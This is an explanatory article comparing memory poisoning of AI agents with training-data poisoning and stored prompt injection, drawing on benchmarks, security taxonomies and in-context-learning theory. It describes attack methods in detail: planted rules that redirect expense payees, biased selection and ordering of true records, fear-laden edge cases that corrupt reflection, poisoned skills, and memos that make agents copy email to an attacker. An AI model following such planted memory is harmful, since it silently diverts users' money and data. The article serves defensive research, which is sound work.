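# Is poisoning an AI agent's memory like poisoning its training data?

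## Agent memory, prompt injection and data poisoning

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a file system. Many agents keep notes from one session and consult them in later ones. An attacker who plants a false or malicious note can change what the agent does weeks later, without having to act again. Security researchers took the word "poisoning" from an older attack on machine learning, in which someone corrupts the examples that a model learns from. But adding a note to an agent's memory doesn't change the model itself, and other researchers classify the same attack as prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

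### Weights, context and memory

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. In an ordinary deployed model, the weights stay fixed while the model answers, but the context changes from one answer to the next. The context consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents, web pages or tool results that the agent has fetched. It is lost when the session ends.

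Persistent memory is text or records that an agent keeps outside the weights and can load into the context of a later session. A larger context window helps recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over to the next one by themselves, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. Persistent memory outlasts the session, as the weights do, but in most agents it can affect the model only when it is loaded into the context as text. One exception that Lin and colleagues describe is MemT-1.0, a design in which each memory update changes a matrix of numbers while the trained parameters stay fixed.

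*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of agent memory. Factual memory holds information such as a user's preferences or a company's policies, experience memory records past actions and their results, and procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows whenever a task seems to match. An expense assistant might store a payee's name as a fact, last month's filing as an experience, and "how to file a report" as a procedure. Agents often build procedures by consolidation, which turns several past experiences into one summary, rule or skill. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as the more damaging target, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does. Lin and colleagues warn that once a poisoned entry is distilled into a general lesson, it may come up more readily in later searches and seem more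 authoritative. The lesson may also draw on several records, which makes its origin harder to trace.

### A false default in an expense assistant

Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as a triple, M = (S, W, R). S is the store, W is the write function, which turns the current context into an update of the store, and R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. A case in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three.

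Suppose an assistant prepares expense summaries, and its records list Northstar Travel as the recipient of the reimbursement for one report. During a session, it processes an imported note containing an instruction to name Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The note's author may have been authorized to supply information but not to set rules for the assistant. The model cannot reliably distinguish information from authorized instructions because it receives the record, the note and the user's request as a single run of text.

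The assistant then saves the note's instruction as a default rule. Dash and colleagues count four channels through which an agent can write to memory like this. Text in the context may order the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given. The system prompt may contain a standing policy, often a vague one such as saving whatever seems important, and the model decides what qualifies. When the context fills up or the session closes, the agent may compress the whole history into a summary and store it. After finishing a task, it may also save its own steps as a reusable skill. An outside party dictates the entry's wording only in the first channel. In the other three, the model chooses the content, so an attacker has to shape the material to make the model store what the attacker wants. Typically, nothing checks the entry before it is stored.

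Someone then removes the note, but the rule stays in memory.

In a later session, the user asks for a routine expense summary. The agent searches its memory, commonly by taking the k entries most similar to the request (top-k retrieval), though some systems match keywords or follow links in a graph. Because the Harbor Clearing rule concerns expense summaries, the search retrieves it and adds it to the context as part of the agent's stored knowledge, with no sign of the note it came from. The model produces a complete and orderly summary with Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

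Wang and colleagues built 288 cases of this kind by crossing 24 attack templates with 12 business settings. In 192 of them, the instruction sits in outside content, like the imported note; in the other 96, it comes directly from a low-privilege collaborator. The later request contains neither the attacker's chosen value nor any prompt to look up the rule. The team ran two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini-2.5-Flash, both models from 2025. When a rule from outside content had entered memory, the agents followed it in 59% to 76% of the later sessions, depending on the pairing of agent and model. In 56% of those sessions on average, the agent made the attacker's choice but completed the legitimate task with no irregularity in its execution, so a user checking whether the work was done would not have noticed the attack.

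These figures exclude every episode in which the agent did not store the rule, and the set-up made storing it likely. The task in the opening session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and an agent that failed to store it got one more prompt. The main tests also let some product state other than memory carry over into the new session. A smaller experiment was less affected by both problems. Claude Code, running the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, saw a web page once, with the malicious instruction inside a seller's image, and carried only its native memory forward. It stored the rule in 52.5% of cases and adopted the attacker's choice in 40%, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean. In a separate test with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues put four unrelated business sessions between the exposure and the request. Among the agents that had stored the rule at the outset,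 adoption fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini.

Studies define "attack success rate" differently. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the finished work contains the attacker's choice. Dash and colleagues count it as successful once the memory store holds the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it, so their average of about 50% across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, measures success at an earlier stage of the cycle.

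### What an attacker must control, and when

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by whether they occur during training or deployment and by what the attacker has to control.

Prompt injection happens at deployment. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions to the model and needs only query access. In the indirect form, the attacker must control a resource that the system will read while it runs, such as a document, web page or email, and the person typing is an innocent user with an ordinary request. Vassilev and colleagues attribute both forms to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database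 executes commands hidden in its input. In an agent without memory, the injected text can influence the model only while it remains in the context.

Data poisoning requires control over part of the training data, and the attacker has to act before or during training. That need not mean breaking into a laboratory. Developers collect training text from all over the web, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on a dataset's list of addresses and replace what is there. After training, the effect sits in the weights and goes wherever the model goes, to every user and every session. (An attacker who can alter the weights directly, or who publishes a doctored model for others to build on, commits model poisoning.)

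A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present, such as an unusual phrase. Someone plants it, usually by poisoning the training data or the model, and a later input containing the trigger sets it off. Until then the model may behave normally, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing, as OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* notes. Some attacks already apply this idea to agent memory. AgentPoison, an early attack, plants backdoors in the records an agent retrieves, while another, MINJA, gets malicious records stored through ordinary queries alone.

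By these definitions, the imported expense note is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controlled one document at deployment and did not alter any training examples. But the attack unfolds more like a backdoor. The note is planted in one session and causes harm in a later one, where the attacker is absent and an ordinary request about expenses acts as the trigger.

### How the standard lists classify it

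The lists that security teams work from reflect the same split. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, has a 2025 entry for data and model poisoning that covers manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning and "embedding" data. Embedding turns text into numerical vectors, and many memory stores index their entries that way, so the definition already extends somewhat beyond the model's weights. As one countermeasure, OWASP suggests keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, where developers can adjust it without retraining the model. An agent's long-term memory is often a database of this sort, so this defense against data poisoning can put information in the same kind of store that memory poisoning targets.

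In December 2025 OWASP issued a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) presented in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Item ASI06 is "Memory & Context Poisoning", and their example is an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. A companion guide, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), describes memory poisoning as going beyond the "static" data poisoning of the older entry to the real-time poisoning of persistent memory. That wording links memory poisoning to data poisoning, but the guide also lists direct prompt injection as a way to carry it out.

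The co-lead of the ASI06 entry also uses the terms loosely. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, which the co-lead wrote in May 2026, describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code and named MemoryTrap. After a developer copied a code repository and approved the routine installation of a dependency, malicious content reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration. It entered the system prompt through the memory, and could then influence other projects and survive a reboot. Anthropic blocked this route by removing user memories from the system prompt. The co-lead calls the result "persistent prompt injection" and later a clear case of memory poisoning.

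SC Media reported that OWASP's newer list for language-model applications, from August 2026, keeps prompt injection first and puts data and model poisoning fifth. According to a summary by the security company Invicti, the prompt injection entry now covers memory persistence. If so, OWASP treats memory poisoning as a form of poisoning on its list for agents and as a longer-lived prompt injection on its list for language-model applications.

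NIST's index of attacks has entries for data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and both forms of prompt injection, but none for agent memory. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has one in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques against AI systems. The entry, *Memory*, is a sub-technique of context poisoning, and by its definition an adversary can insert memories through direct or indirect prompt injection. The definition also refers loosely to persisting "changes to the LLM", although the language model does not change. ATLAS uses "poisoning" broadly, to mean tainting what the model will read. The parent entry, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, includes tampering with a single conversation thread, and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content that an attacker leaves where an agent's tool will fetch it. Neither requires training or long-term memory.

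The term "poisoning" comes from research on training data, and the practical question is which of that research's results also apply to agent memory. The research offers estimates of how many corrupted examples an attack needs, proofs that up to a stated number of them cannot change a model's output, and methods for removing the influence of chosen data afterwards. All of these results concern training, which combines many examples into one set of weights, whereas an agent can retrieve a single memory entry and give the model its full text. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only in part, because they look for explicit malicious instructions, and a false statement about who receives a reimbursement need not contain one.

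## The case that writing to memory is a form of training

One definition of a continual learner covers any agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. These updates can be to the model's weights, a memory bank, the agent's tools or its scaffold, the program that surrounds the model and controls its input. How well the agent learns depends on how steadily it updates, how much useful knowledge it gains from each experience and how much it forgets. A coding assistant that keeps a file of project instructions already qualifies as a weak continual learner, as does the expense assistant that saved the Harbor Clearing rule.

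On this view, anyone who can get text into an agent's memory can get examples into its training set. But the definition isn't enough to support the argument, since a broad enough notion of learning would also cover a sticky note on a monitor. The argument also depends on whether storing an example affects a model much as training on it would, and whether the two processes fail in the same ways.

### Examples in the context as a change of weights

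A language model given sixteen countries and their capitals can usually name the capital of a seventeenth, although its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) showed how a network could do this by imitating a step of ordinary training.

Take a simple model that predicts y = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, and give it N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). One step of gradient descent, the procedure by which training reduces error, changes the weights by

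ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

where η sets the size of the step. For a new input x, the prediction therefore shifts by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)(xᵢ · x).

Each example adds its error to the sum, weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain attention layers that also sum contributions from items in the context, weighted by similarity. An attention layer can therefore compute the same sum without changing W. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down layer weights that make the two calculations identical. When they trained such layers from scratch on small regression problems, typically with ten examples each, training produced matching weights.

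The proof covers linear regression and a "linear" attention layer, which omits the softmax, a normalizing step that standard transformers use. The team expected the result to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, studied LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. In-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples and in how they changed the model's output distribution. The claim that in-context learning *is* gradient descent therefore remains unproved for real language models, and this evidence counts against it.

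Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something weaker that applies far more widely. They compare two passes through a transformer block, one with a context C and one without. Let A(C, x) be the attention layer's output for a token x when the context is present, A(x) its output when the context is absent, and W the first weight matrix in the network that follows. The second pass gives exactly the same result as the first if it uses W + ΔW, with

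ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Multiplying this ΔW by A(x) gives W(A(C, x) − A(x)), which is exactly what the missing context would have added. The matrix has rank one, so it changes the layer's response along only one input direction. The result does not require simplified attention, and it holds for any prompt and even for untrained weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to later blocks and other token positions and tested it on toy regression tasks. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to the multi-layer designs of current models. When they tested it on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the model with patched weights and no prompt generated the same text as the original did with the prompt.

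The theorem shows only that patching the weights would give the same answer; no computer applies the patch during an ordinary answer. The patch also depends on the token x, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute it for every token the model produced. Dherin and colleagues can approximate a context with one fixed patch, which they tried on a single-layer model doing regression, but they don't expect an exact one to exist for transformers in general. They also show that the patches follow the form of gradient descent as the context grows, but concede that any series of additive changes can be written that way. They derive a recognizable training objective only for linear attention with specially chosen weights. In regression experiments, though, the implicit changes closely paralleled those from real fine-tuning.

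The theorem's generality is a drawback for the question of poisoning. It applies equally to a list of worked examples and a one-line command, so if it makes memory poisoning a kind of training, it makes every prompt injection a kind of training too.

A more direct test is to compare a model's behaviour when the same examples are put in its context and when they are used to fine-tune it. Skianis and Likas (2026) did this in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and six simple tasks such as antonyms, past tenses and doubling a number. With no examples, the model got almost nothing right. Sixteen examples in the context raised its accuracy to 89.3%, and four methods of fine-tuning on the same sixteen raised it to between 86.5% and 88.2%. A fixed version of the Dherin patch, tuned only for layer and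 scale, reached 13%.

The fine-tuned models also gave the same output as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of items, mostly because both were right. When the prompted model made a mistake, the fine-tuned models repeated it only 13% to 18% of the time. Prompting and fine-tuning teach the task about equally well but don't produce the same model.

Agents often store how a task turned out along with what they did, and in theory a model can use such records in a way that resembles learning from rewards. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) constructed attention weights that favour high-scoring examples, much as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, favours actions that earned a reward. In their tests, several language models shifted their outputs towards the high-scoring examples. The construction again relies on a simplified model. If real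 agents work at all similarly, an attacker who stages a successful task supplies a reward as well as an example.

### Retrieval brings the examples back

The obvious objection is that these effects end with the session, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its change.

The reply is that retrieval puts the examples back into the agent's context. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) write an agent's response to a request q as B(M, q), where M is the agent's memory. The weights are the other part of the state that determines the response. Training changes the weights, and a memory write changes M. Either change lasts until something reverses it. To a user who sends the same request every month, it makes little difference which one changed.

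Some changes to the weights, like stored memory entries, have no effect until a matching request arrives. A backdoor is one example, and Skianis and Likas found others. They had frontier models edit the small model's weights directly, without gradient descent, and the editors often wrote the task into a few hidden units that respond only to the format of the prompt. When the prompt was reworded as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13% with the edits by one editor, Claude Fable 5.1, but was still 89% with examples in the context. (Much of this brittleness came from the editors' instructions. When the researchers told editors that four wordings would count, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%.) So a change to the weights can have a narrower trigger than a note in the context.

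This reply depends on how well the search works and on the assumption that the agent only retrieves what it stored. Consolidation supports the training view more strongly. When an agent consolidates its memories into a rule and applies that rule to new situations, it is generalizing from examples, which is the purpose of training. It can also generalize wrongly even when every example is true.

### How true experiences teach a false rule

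MemForm is a benchmark for this process. In each scenario, one action is right under a narrow condition and another is right otherwise. For example, a customer-support agent should merge two tickets when their account and order numbers match and keep them apart when they do not. Usually the agent reads a few past experiences and condenses them into a memory of at most 120 words. It then decides a new case using only that memory. Pan and colleagues interfere at five points and compare the result with an undisturbed version.

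| Point of intervention | What changes | What stays the same | Attack success across six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The text of the memory itself | The later task | 20.4–90.6% |
| Evidence | Invented records replace some true ones | The number of records | 19.1–78.5% |
| Scope | The situations in which true records support each action | The number of records and the truth of each | 46.9–71.3% |
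| Selection | Which records the agent keeps | The pool of records and the number kept | 52.4–84.3% |
| Path | The order in which the agent takes in the records | The records and the updating procedure | 37.1–95.1% |

A language model drafted the scenarios, a program turned them into 1,016 paired cases, and two reviewers inspected every one. An attack counts as successful only if the agent chooses correctly with no memory and with the clean memory, but makes the attacker's choice with the poisoned one. On multiple-choice tasks, the average success rate over the five points ranged from 35.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5 to 84.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. When the agents answered in their own words, the range was 49.0% to 87.1%. With clean memories, the models erred less than 4% of the time.

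The first two interventions require a lie, but the last three use only successful experiences that are authentic within the scenario. Suppose an agent once merged two unverified tickets and the customer was satisfied. The record is true, but it doesn't show that merging unverified tickets is a good policy. In the Scope cases, the poisoned history contains successes inside the narrow condition, described to stress the benefit of the action, plus a few lucky ones outside it. The clean history has counterexamples in their place. Given the poisoned history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still chose correctly on 99.4% of questions inside the condition, but on only 26.7% of those outside it. It had learned a rule that was sound inside the condition and applied it too broadly.

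An attacker can do similar damage by influencing which records the agent leaves out. The agent keeps four records from a pool of about nine. On the questions that counted towards the attack, DeepSeek chose correctly 28.8% of the time with the attacker's subset and 96.2% with the whole pool. The subset is a biased sample, which is a familiar problem in training data too.

Claude-Sonnet-5 resisted falsehoods fairly well. Attacks using invented content or invented evidence each succeeded about 20% of the time, while Scope and Selection attacks succeeded 46.9% and 52.4% of the time. The comparison is rough because each rate rests on a different set of questions, but a model that resists falsehoods can evidently still draw the wrong lesson from true records. Filters that read one record at a time can catch little in these cases because each record is true. Pan and colleagues tried five defences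 on DeepSeek, and the best lowered average attack success from 58.8% to 50.6%. Nearly all of that gain came on the Path cases.

These laboratory measurements of susceptibility give little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in practice. Pan and colleagues set the retained records and their order directly. They did show that an outsider who controlled only the timing of events could produce the same memories, but they assumed complete control over timing and no competing events. The tasks are also narrow. Every scenario offers three actions and tests one kind of mistake, and the researchers sort even free-form answers into categories fixed in advance. A single bounded choice cannot show what an agent would do over a long job with real tools, where it might meet evidence against its rule or do damage that no option on the list describes. The benchmark also counts only questions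 that the agent answers correctly without any memory, so it measures how memory harms judgement and cannot test whether memory can give an agent an ability it lacked, as training can.

### The order of the lessons

The Path cases are the closest comparison with an attack on training. The agent has six records, three in favour of each action, and merges them into its memory one at a time. The clean and poisoned versions contain the same records, but the clean order ends with records that support the right action and the poisoned order ends with records that support the wrong one. Changing the order alone made the attack succeed on 56.8% of DeepSeek's eligible questions and 95.1% of Gemini's.

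Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, had earlier attacked the training of neural networks by changing only the order of the data. Training usually updates the weights after each batch of examples. To a first approximation, the total change is proportional to the sum of the batches' gradients at the starting weights, which is the same in any order. The next term, proportional to the square of the learning rate, depends on order because each later gradient is computed at weights that earlier batches have already changed. An attacker can order the data so that these effects lead the model away from what it was meant to learn.

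On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, rearranging whole batches cut test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Redistributing individual images among the batches cut it to about 30%. On a text-classification task, rearranging whole batches made almost no difference. Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor by filling batches with genuine images whose combined gradient approximated that of doctored ones. It worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 68% when the attacker did not, compared with 99% for doctored images. This attack is closer to MemForm's Selection than to its Path, since it works mainly by choosing which genuine examples the model learns from at a given moment.

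Order matters in both settings because the learner updates from a state that earlier examples have shaped, though the details differ. In MemForm, much of the effect is recency. When Pan and colleagues kept a record supporting the right action in last place and shuffled the others, the agent made the attacker's choice on only 9.4% of questions. But even with the attacker's record fixed in last place, the order of the other five changed the outcome for more than half the questions.

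The effect also depends on how the agent updates its memory. When the agent consolidated all the records together, attack success fell to 0.0% for DeepSeek and 1.7% for Claude. When it gave extra weight to recent experience, success rose to 99.3% and 58.0%, respectively. Similarly, the order of training examples doesn't matter in gradient descent if it sums over all of them before changing any weight. In a store that only files and retrieves separate records, order had no effect in any of 209 cases. This part of the analogy with training therefore holds for agents that merge each experience into a running summary, but not for agents that only look up records. Agents that keep a running summary resemble models that update after every example, for which researchers have developed a mathematical theory of poisoning.

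### Attacks on reflection and skill-building

MemForm starts from experiences that are already in place. Two other studies examined how an attacker might supply them. In *OEP* ("obsessive experience poisoning"), Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MemHarmBench, targeted agents that reflect on past tasks and save general rules. The attacker has only a user's access and submits edge cases from a domain, each with a solution that is correct for that case but fails on ordinary problems. Each submission also describes a severe consequence of not using the method, such as a system crash or a missed diagnosis. The agent checks the solution, finds it correct and saves a rule to use the method generally.

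Without an attack, reflection helped a simple agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It solved 82.6% of school mathematics problems with no memory and 91.4% with it. After the attack it solved 40.3%. The attack also cut its accuracy with memory on medical exam questions from 87.1% to 42.9%, and raised the average number of steps on tool-use tasks from 1.18 to 2.87, which costs the operator money. OpenClaw with the newer GPT-5.4 dropped from 98.9% to 28.6% in mathematics, but only from 93.1% to 69.4% in medicine. The attack does its damage through the same process that improves the agent.

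Wang and colleagues compare their method to clean-label poisoning, an attack on training data in which every example carries a correct label. The comparison makes the method sound somewhat cleaner than it is, because although the solutions it supplies are true, its success depends mostly on a threatened catastrophe that is hypothetical and written to frighten. With the problem alone, the attack succeeded in 8.9% of the mathematics tests. Adding the correct solution raised this to 14.6%, and adding the threatened catastrophe raised it to 59.1%. The attack was also weak when ordinary cases made up most of the batch on which the agent reflected, and strongest when the attacker's cases filled it. Once the rule existed, its effect lasted, and the attack still succeeded in 72% of tool-use tests after 50 ordinary requests. An auditing model that looked for harmful or false content cut the success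 rates of four older attacks to below 15% in mathematics, but this attack still succeeded in 40.3% of tests.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that turn successful runs into reusable skills. The attacker can choose which successful runs the agent learns from and attach notes to them, which is more access than an ordinary user has, but cannot change what happened in a run or whether it passed verification. The attacker picks runs in which a particular behaviour contributed to the success and adds an explanation that credits it. The runs come from several categories of task, so the behaviour looks like the common factor. The agent then extracts a skill that recommends the behaviour without the conditions that made it appropriate, and the skill can remain after the records it came from are gone.

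With fifteen such runs and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success rates ranged from 17.9% to 95.7% across three tasks and two skill-building systems. The highest rate came with the system Trace2Skill on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. With the same system and test, the attack succeeded 23.5% of the time after five runs and 73.5% after ten. Writing code was harder to corrupt, with success rates of 36.6% or less. As with OEP, the true record alone was not enough for the attack to work. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the full attack reduced the agent's accuracy with AutoSkill, the other system, to 24%. When Zhang and colleagues removed either the explanatory notes or the arrangement across categories, accuracy returned to 96%, slightly above its level without an attack.

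AutoSkill retrieves skills that seem relevant, while Trace2Skill loads them before every task. On PAWS, the attack succeeded 17.9% of the time with AutoSkill and 95.7% with Trace2Skill, but on HANS the rates were nearly equal, at 73.7% and 71.1%. The systems also extract skills differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of constant loading. Still, when a skill is loaded before every task without a search, the objection that its influence ends with the session is weak.

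## The case that nothing has been trained and the attack is a stored injection

None of the attacks on agent memory described so far changes the model's weights. If you replace the poisoned agent's memory with a clean copy, the agent behaves as it did before, because the underlying model is the same. On the opposing view, this shows that the agent hasn't been trained, and has only read a malicious entry that it reads again each time it retrieves it.

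### Looking up and learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's policy post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) states this view plainly. It distinguishes memory from continual learning, which it defines narrowly as a model's weights changing while it serves users. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks the name up in its context and its weights stay the same. An operator who finds a harmful document in the memory store can delete it, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the parameters themselves, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

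The weights also hold the model's safety training. The weights that produce refusals aren't isolated from the rest, so a model that kept updating on its users' reactions could gradually unlearn its refusals. A memory entry may lead a model to drop a refusal in the sessions that load it, but the safety training remains after the entry is removed. Because the weights don't change, tests from before release also remain accurate for the model, though not necessarily for the agent built around it.

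Because a memory entry comes back as text, the model has a chance to reject it. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the plain-text files that two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read as memory. One instruction was to add code that prints the user's private key, another to install an outdated package with known security flaws, and a third to recommend a particular credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed the private-key instruction in ten trials. In a longer test with several sessions, GPT-5.2 removed that instruction from its files in all ten runs and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both wrote their own rules against revealing secrets. No current model can search its own weights and remove what it learned from a bad training example.

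However, the models mostly rejected what looked malicious. Opus still installed the outdated package in nine of ten trials, and GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card in all ten. Opus recognized the credit-card rule as an injection and ignored it, but usually left it in the file and asked the user whether to delete it. A weaker model that opened the file later might obey the rule.

### Stored scripts and tainted data

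Web security offers a closer comparison. Suppose someone posts a review containing program code on an online shop's website. If the site is badly written, the browser of anyone who opens the page will run the code as though the shop had supplied it. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS. In the reflected form, the code is in a doctored link and runs only for people who click it. In the stored form, the site saves the code in its database and sends it to everyone who later opens the page.

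Gadgil and colleagues liken ordinary indirect prompt injection to reflected XSS and the memory version to stored XSS. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison to define the attack, which they call "cross-session stored prompt injection". They don't present the term as an alternative to "memory poisoning". In their usage, "direct" and "indirect" describe how the attacker's text arrives, "memory poisoning" describes what it corrupts, and their own term describes the whole course of the attack from one session to another.

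They also compare the attack to taint tracking, a technique for following untrusted data through a program. The tracker marks data that comes from outside, copies the mark to anything the program computes from it, and raises an alarm if marked data reaches a sensitive operation, such as running a command. In the expense case, the imported note would carry the mark, and so would the rule the agent derived from it and the summary that named Harbor Clearing. The taint comparison explains how the attacker's influence passes from one stored object to the next, while the XSS comparison explains the delay between planting and harm.

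### Memory as a stage of malware

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay for a general audience, goes further and treats such attacks as a kind of malware, which it calls promptware. A kill chain is the sequence of steps in an intrusion, and defenders use it to look for places to interrupt the attack. The essay lists seven steps, though an attack can skip some. The attacker gets text into the model's context (initial access), overcomes the model's safety training (privilege escalation) and finds out what the agent can reach (reconnaissance). The attacker then secures a lasting place in the system (persistence), opens a channel for new orders (command and control), spreads to other systems or users (lateral movement) and achieves the goal of the attack.

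Ordinary malware persists by restarting after a reboot, whereas promptware persists by getting into something the agent will read again. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of doing this. Text in a mailbox, calendar or document collection has no effect until a search retrieves it as relevant. Text in a feature such as ChatGPT's "memories" enters every later conversation without a search. An agent's memory is therefore one of several places where an attack can persist, and a poisoned email that the agent never saved to memory can have much the same effect.

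Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and research demonstrations. None of the three from 2023 involved persistence, but twelve of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. They chose prominent cases, so the figures show what attackers can do, not how often they do it. In one demonstration from October 2024, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory told it to keep fetching new commands from a page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The attacker could then change the commands without touching the memory again. This is familiar behaviour for malware, and it doesn't fit well with the idea of a corrupted training set. Even so, Schneier and colleagues sometimes use the language of training in the essay, describing injected text as part of material "incorporated into the AI's learning".

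### From injection to harm in four stages

Xie and colleagues divide the attack into injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. They write the model's context at any step as C = A(I, H, p, q), where I is the developer's instructions, H is the history of the current session, p is whatever the agent has loaded from its stored state, q is the current input, and A is the procedure that assembles them. Stored text affects the model only when it becomes part of p. The attacker cannot write to the store directly or force the agent to load anything, and does not need to know what the victim will later ask.

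To measure the stages, the researchers built 486 cases in online retail, travel and finance. In each case, an agent modelled on OpenClaw first received the adversarial request and could save something. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation but kept the stored state, and started a new session with an innocent request. They ran each case three times with each of five models: GLM-5.1, GPT-5-mini, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the much older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

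| Stage | In the expense case | Average success | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | The agent reads the imported note | Part of the set-up | – |
| Persistence | It saves the Harbor Clearing rule | 77.4% of attempts | The model refused (71.3% of failures) |
| Incorporation | A later session loads the rule | 86.3% of saved items | The agent did not search its memory (79.4%) |
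| Activation | The summary names Harbor Clearing | 64.6% of loaded items | The agent kept to its existing criteria (52.7%) |

The full attack succeeded 41.9% of the time. (Multiplying the three averages gives about 43%, because the average of a product differs from the product of averages.) The stage at which it failed varied by model. In the retail cases, attacks on GLM-5.1 mostly failed at the write, since the model saved the attacker's content only 37.0% of the time but acted on it every time it loaded it. Attacks on Llama mostly failed after the write. It saved the content 96.3% of the time but acted on 39.6% of what it loaded. A defender who saw only the overall success rate would miss this difference.

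Agents loaded the content every time from files they read by default, but only about half the time from stores they had to search.

Success rates varied most with the attacker's goal. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, attacks on the agent's tool use 35.5%, and attacks on its preferences only 6.8%. Xie and colleagues explain this by how much authority each goal requires. A model readily accepts a stored fact as background, but a planted preference has to displace the criteria the model already uses to choose. The name "prompt injection" fits this result poorly, since the attack worked best when the stored text could be a plain statement with no instruction in it.

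The 77.4% write rate was measured by giving the agent the adversarial request as its task, so it does not measure the chance that a stray web page will get into an agent's memory. Gadgil and colleagues briefly tried to use outside content to make their coding agents overwrite memory files, but this did not easily work. They attributed this to the agents treating those files as more privileged than other text, and planted their instructions by hand instead.

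### Storing without acting

Xie's figures don't show whether a model that stores an instruction but doesn't act on it has resisted the attack. Leong (2026) studied this in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* with 29 hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attacker's document was a fake compliance memo requiring the agent to copy all outgoing email to an outside "audit" address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked it to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack counted as successful if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address.

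Seven models did so in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never emailed the attacker, although they had the attacker's address in memory in 40, 33 and 31 of their 40 runs, respectively. But the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news to put in it, and the three models sent just one email of any kind across those 120 runs. The stored instruction took effect when the task involved sending email. When Leong supplied the news and asked the models to send the update, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in five and Haiku in six.

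An earlier version of the paper concluded that leading models often store such rules but rarely act on them. Leong withdrew that claim after finding a bug that saved a short label instead of the rule. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in all ten runs with the bug fixed and in none with it restored.

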